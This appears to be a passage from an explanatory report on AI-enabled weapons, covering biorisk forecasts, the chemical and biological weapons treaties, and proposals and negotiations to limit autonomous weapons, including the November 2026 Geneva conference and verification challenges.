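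Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that few people want to carry out such an attack, and those who do rarely have the necessary expertise and resources. Amodei fears that AI will give the expertise to people who have only the motive. That would remove one reason attacks are rare, but the evidence so far suggests that several others would remain.

Forecasters seem to agree that novices' skill is only part of the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift. That ratio would follow, for example, if a quarter of today's risk came from people whom AI would make five times as likely to succeed, and the rest of the risk stayed the same.

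*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. They placed AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, a single category, among the five most severe, and gave it more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical safeguards. This figure can't be used as an estimate of the danger from chemical or biological weapons, because the category also includes computer viruses and autonomous weapons, and $100 billion in financial losses could count as a catastrophe.

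### Why the treaty bans still apply

Two treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, however they are made or delivered. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or keeping biological agents and toxins of types or in quantities not justified by peaceful purposes such as medicine. The ban applies "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers an agent that AI helped to design. It also covers equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes.

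The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also defines a weapon mainly by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use, such as industry or research, and its type and amount are consistent with that use. The treaty therefore covers toxic chemicals that nobody had thought of in 1997, without needing an amendment.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use riot-control agents but forbids states to use them as a method of warfare. Dropping these agents on enemy soldiers from a drone breaks this rule whether a pilot or a program releases them. An autonomous drone with ordinary explosives falls outside both this convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, so a state could lawfully have the drone but not the chemical payload.

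Both treaties also forbid states from helping anyone acquire these weapons, and require them to enforce the bans within their own territory. AI companies are not parties to the treaties, so national law determines their duties. A company that knowingly helped someone build a weapon would probably break the law in most countries. A company's duties are less clear if its chatbot gives dangerous advice to a user whose purpose is unknown.

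A clear ban can still be hard to enforce. The OPCW can send inspectors to chemical plants, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent body, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining it. In September 2025 President Trump proposed using AI to help verify the ban on biological weapons. Software might detect suspicious patterns in trade records or scientific publications, but the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon, so inspectors would still need to go inside and ask what the work was for.

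## Would limits on autonomous weapons work?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The laws of war apply to them, but those laws mostly govern whom an army may attack and how, not which machines it may build. Most governments say they want new rules, but they disagree about what to forbid and whether the rules should be binding.

### Four proposals

The broadest proposal would ban every weapon that works without human control. It would address more of the dangers than any other proposal, because a person would stay involved wherever machines might start a flash war or carry out a criminal order. Its weakness is that "control" can mean different things. The ban would cover the anti-missile guns that navies have used for decades if control means that a person approves each target, but almost nothing if it only means that someone could switch the weapon off.

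Some governments use "ban" in this weaker sense. Germany's Foreign Office wants to prohibit fully autonomous weapons that are entirely beyond human command, according to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*. Few commanders would want a weapon like that, so an army would lose very little by giving it up. The ban China has supported is similarly narrow.

The International Committee of the Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't adequately predict. It would allow others with human supervision and limits on their targets, area, duration and number of attacks. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots takes a similar position but would also ban weapons that people can't meaningfully control.

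The Red Cross objects to autonomous weapons that target people, however rarely the machines make mistakes. In KPBS's *Killer robots*, its legal adviser Georgia Hinds called this "a moral red line" that better technology cannot fix. Anyone who agrees with Ronald Arkin that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do will find a permanent ban hard to accept. But in 2019 Arkin, Stuart Russell and Paul Scharre, who disagree about much else, joined four other researchers in proposing a temporary moratorium on these weapons. A rule against targeting people is therefore a promising basis for compromise.

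A much narrower proposal would ban only swarms large enough to cause mass casualties. It fits Zachary Kallenborn's view that such swarms are weapons of mass destruction, and it would leave armies free to use autonomous weapons in smaller numbers. The limit would have to apply to a state's whole arsenal, because a state could get around a limit of 1,000 drones per swarm by launching ten swarms of 999.

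The last option is to rely on existing law and national policy. Deliberate attacks on civilians are already war crimes, and many states have to review new weapons before using them. But each program in a flash war might appear to act in lawful self-defence. The laws of war also don't cover ordinary policing, so they offer little protection against a ruler who turns machines on protesters. Human rights law does cover it, but a ruler willing to shoot protesters may ignore that law.

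The table shows how each proposal would probably treat four weapons.

| Weapon | Ban on all weapons without human control | Red Cross position | Ban on mass-casualty swarms | Existing law and national policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's automatic anti-missile gun | Depends on the meaning of "control" | Allowed, with limits | Allowed | Allowed |
| Drone sent to hit any enemy radar | Probably forbidden | Allowed, with limits | Allowed | Allowed |
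| Robot that patrols a street and shoots people it identifies as enemies | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed if it can be used lawfully |
| 100,000 drones that hunt people in a city | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably legal to build, illegal to use on civilians |

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Most of the diplomacy on autonomous weapons has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. If each had an independent 99 percent chance of accepting a text, all 128 would accept it only about 28 percent of the time. Governments' decisions aren't independent, because they influence one another, but a rule that needs every state's consent will usually be weak.

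Experts from the member states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In September 2026 they agreed on a text that defines these weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A March draft had described such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. That wording would probably cover a simple drone and the software that gives it targets, if the two together attacked without a person's approval.

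HeadTopics reports that the September text left out requirements for traceability, predictability and reliability, and did not cover the use of AI to choose targets, as the Israeli army had done in Gaza. In March, the United States had objected to the phrase "human control" and reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care", which is closer to the wording of its own directive.

The treaty's Review Conference, held every five years, opened in Geneva on November 16. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners asked for a binding protocol to be negotiated within a year.

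Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Delegates continued the talks informally. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that several supporters of binding rules softened their position in the final hours because they feared getting nothing.

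On November 21, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. The campaigner Magnus Løvold writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, said only that some delegations had objected to the word.

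The mandate does not settle whether the instrument will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. The experts will recommend its legal status and may propose a binding protocol. Governments will decide in 2028, when any state that opposes binding rules can still block them.

Press accounts agree that Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules, but they conflict about Europe. Citing the Guardian, Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that European and NATO states, along with Ukraine, China and Iran, supported a new protocol or were open to one. The same article also lists Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of a new binding law. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats named Britain,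 South Korea, Japan and Turkey as resisting binding rules, while France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts.

Germany's own statement largely resolves the conflict in its case. The Foreign Office said it was ready to help negotiate a binding protocol that every state could accept, but would also consider other mandates that could win consensus. Germany was therefore willing to accept binding rules but did not insist on them. China's position is harder to judge from these reports, because it could sincerely support a protocol and still want it to cover almost none of the weapons it plans to build.

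### The UN vote and routes around consensus

In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. The Red Cross describes it as a call to negotiate an instrument and says 163 states supported it. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the same number.

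Support has been roughly flat for three years. In 2023 the committee approved a similar resolution by 164 votes to 5, with Russia and India against and China and Israel abstaining, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). In November 2025 it approved that year's resolution by 156 to 5, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly adopted the same resolution a month later by 164 to 6, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). A difference of seven or eight votes may therefore mean only that some delegations were absent.

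But the requests in these resolutions have become stronger. The 2023 resolution mainly asked for governments' views and a report, while the 2025 one called on the Geneva forum to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations". This makes the steady support more impressive than it looks from the vote counts alone. Still, voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than joining a treaty does, and only around 100 states backed binding rules in Geneva.

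The General Assembly decides by majority, so supporters could use it to start treaty talks that Russia could not veto. The Arms Control Association described this option in 2023, and there is a precedent. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and within a week the Assembly adopted it by vote. Supporters could also negotiate outside the UN, as states did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

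A majority of countries can adopt a treaty but can't make the other countries join it. Diplomats warned that a ban would be of little use if the countries that signed it made no autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). Similarly, no nuclear power has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

The mine ban suggests the warning is too pessimistic for cheap weapons. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out, but more than 160 states joined and destroyed over 55 million mines. Small states may need such a ban more to restrain their neighbours and dry up the export market than to disarm the great powers. A treaty among a hundred states would do little to stop a flash war between China and the United States, but it might keep autonomous weapons out of many civil wars.

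### Can inspectors detect a software change?

Inspectors can't tell whether a drone is autonomous by looking at it. Even if they read its code, the owner could load a different program the next morning. Inspectors would also need access to military secrets, which few governments would allow. These problems are a very serious objection to a treaty that requires human approval of every attack.

One reply is to limit things that inspectors can see. The simplest example is a minimum weight for armed drones, which inspectors can check with a set of scales. A truck that carries two tonnes can hold 20,000 drones weighing 100 grams each, but at most 4,000 if the minimum is 500 grams, so anyone planning to kill 20,000 people would need at least five trucks. This limit would have little effect on present armies, since the small drones used in Ukraine typically weigh a few kilograms with their warheads.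 Raising it to ten kilograms would ban most of those drones, and neither side would agree to that during the war.

Limits on numbers are harder to check. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missiles because there were only thousands of them, in silos or on large vehicles. Ukraine builds drones by the million, many of them in small workshops, and civilian drones use the same parts. If a limit covered only autonomous drones, an inspector would also be unable to tell which drones counted, because autonomy depends on software. Limits might work better for launchers that release hundreds of armed drones at once, because these launchers are larger, there are fewer of them, and they have no civilian use.

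After an attack, investigators can partly check whether a ban on targeting people was violated. Wounds, wreckage and video can show whether a weapon was built to damage vehicles or to kill people on foot, but investigators often can't tell whether software or a pilot chose the victim. In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check whether a human made that choice. A state would keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and did, and promptly give an outside body a digital fingerprint of the record. If later accused of an autonomous attack, the state would have to produce the record, which would no longer match the fingerprint if it had been changed.

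Such records would not expose an operator who approved every target without looking, and a state could claim that the enemy had destroyed the equipment. But they would put the burden of proof on the accused state, and repeated missing records would be suspicious.

Cheating also becomes easier to detect as it becomes more dangerous. In the earlier example, an attack on 10,000 targets within five minutes needed about 330 people to approve it. If a state regularly practised such attacks with only 20 operators, other states would have a fair chance of detecting this through satellites or spies. The state could practise in simulations instead, but then it would go to war with a swarm that had never flown at that scale.

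A government could obey a treaty for years and then install autonomous software on a million piloted drones at the start of a war. No inspection of the drones could rule this out. Verification is therefore much better suited to preventing specialised weapons for mass killing than to guaranteeing that a person approves every attack in a major war.

### The chemical weapons analogy

Russell argues that the ban on chemical weapons shows a treaty can keep cheap weapons from being mass-produced. Many chemical weapons are cheap compared with nuclear ones, chemists have understood how to make them for decades, and some of the ingredients have peaceful uses. Even so, by July 2023 the states that joined the ban had destroyed all of the chemical agents they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, under international supervision.

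Syria joined the ban on chemical weapons in 2013 but used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017. Still, Syria never produced chemical weapons on the scale of the Cold War programmes, and its attacks led to sanctions and air strikes. A ban can fail in individual cases and still greatly reduce the number of weapons in the world, which matters most when weapons are dangerous because they can be used in large numbers.

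The analogy with the chemical weapons ban is weaker for autonomous weapons in general. Armies gave up chemical weapons partly because they were unreliable, whereas small drones have proved very effective in Ukraine. The ban also lists particular substances that companies must declare above certain quantities. Autonomous drones have no equivalent component, because phones and delivery drones use similar cameras and chips.

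Russell's argument supports a ban on swarms designed to kill large numbers of civilians much more strongly than it supports a ban on every weapon without human control. As with nerve gas, most armies have little need for such swarms and most people would find them repugnant. A list of controlled goods could include finished swarms and their launchers, even if it couldn't include cameras.

### Would a ban stop terrorists?

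A treaty will not deter someone who is prepared to commit murder. Scharre doubts that a ban would help against terrorists, because nobody can keep them from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute supports a treaty, but she also told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can buy or even create autonomous weapons.

But a treaty can affect what such a person could buy. Before the Geneva conference, the UN human rights office warned that such weapons could become increasingly easy for armed groups and criminals to get unless states prohibit them. If armies bought tested swarms in large numbers, some would eventually reach the black market, as rifles and portable missiles have. Without those purchases, a group would have to build its own.

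Governments could also regulate civilian drones. In their 2019 proposal, Arkin, Russell, Scharre and their colleagues suggested controls on large sales, software that keeps drones out of certain areas, and control systems built into chips that nobody can reprogram. A shop could sell two drones without reporting the buyer but ask questions about an order for 5,000. A government that opposes a treaty could still adopt these measures, because they would not require a ban on military weapons.

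Software is the weakest part of this defence, because a targeting program can be copied around the world in minutes and no treaty could recall it, whereas border officials can seize a shipment of drones. Scharre is therefore right about small attacks. A ban would help against terrorists mainly by keeping the largest attacks out of their reach, and it would help less if a state built the weapons first and lost control of the software.

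### Would states that comply lose wars?

A government may support a ban in principle but fear that a rival will cheat or refuse to join. That fear can also lead countries to leave a ban they have already joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, kept to the mine ban for years while they considered a major war unlikely. In 2025 they decided to leave it because they thought they might need mines to stop an invasion.

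How much a military would lose depends on which proposal it accepted. A requirement that a person approve every shot could be disastrous for a ship under missile attack. The Red Cross position would let the ship defend itself automatically. It would also allow terminal guidance, in which a drone steers itself to its target at the end of its flight. This provides most of the benefit of autonomy where jammers cover only that last stretch. Drones that lose contact earlier would still be allowed to choose vehicles as targets.

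Militaries would mainly have to give up drones that hunt foot soldiers after losing contact with their operators. This would be a real loss in Ukraine, where much of the infantry moves on foot. But if the Guardian's account is correct, Ukraine was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. A country fighting for its survival would be unlikely to take that position if it thought any protocol would make it lose. Taking that position before there was a text required no concessions, though, and Ukraine could still reject strict rules.

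A narrow ban is easier to keep. In 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely, and they have largely complied. Armies could still use lasers for aiming and measuring distance, so they gave up little under the ban.

A treaty could also let states respond in kind if an enemy broke it first. Many governments reserved this right when they joined the 1925 agreement against using poison gas. In the Second World War, the main powers in Europe had large stocks of gas but did not use it against one another on the battlefield, partly because they feared retaliation. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, both against opponents who could not retaliate effectively.

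For autonomous weapons, such a clause would let an army keep the software ready without using it, making the army less likely to lose a war because it had obeyed the treaty. But one mistaken accusation could release both sides from their promises within hours. The clause would be safer if an army first had to show an outside body evidence of the violation, and if some rules, such as the ban on swarms for killing civilians, had no exception at all.
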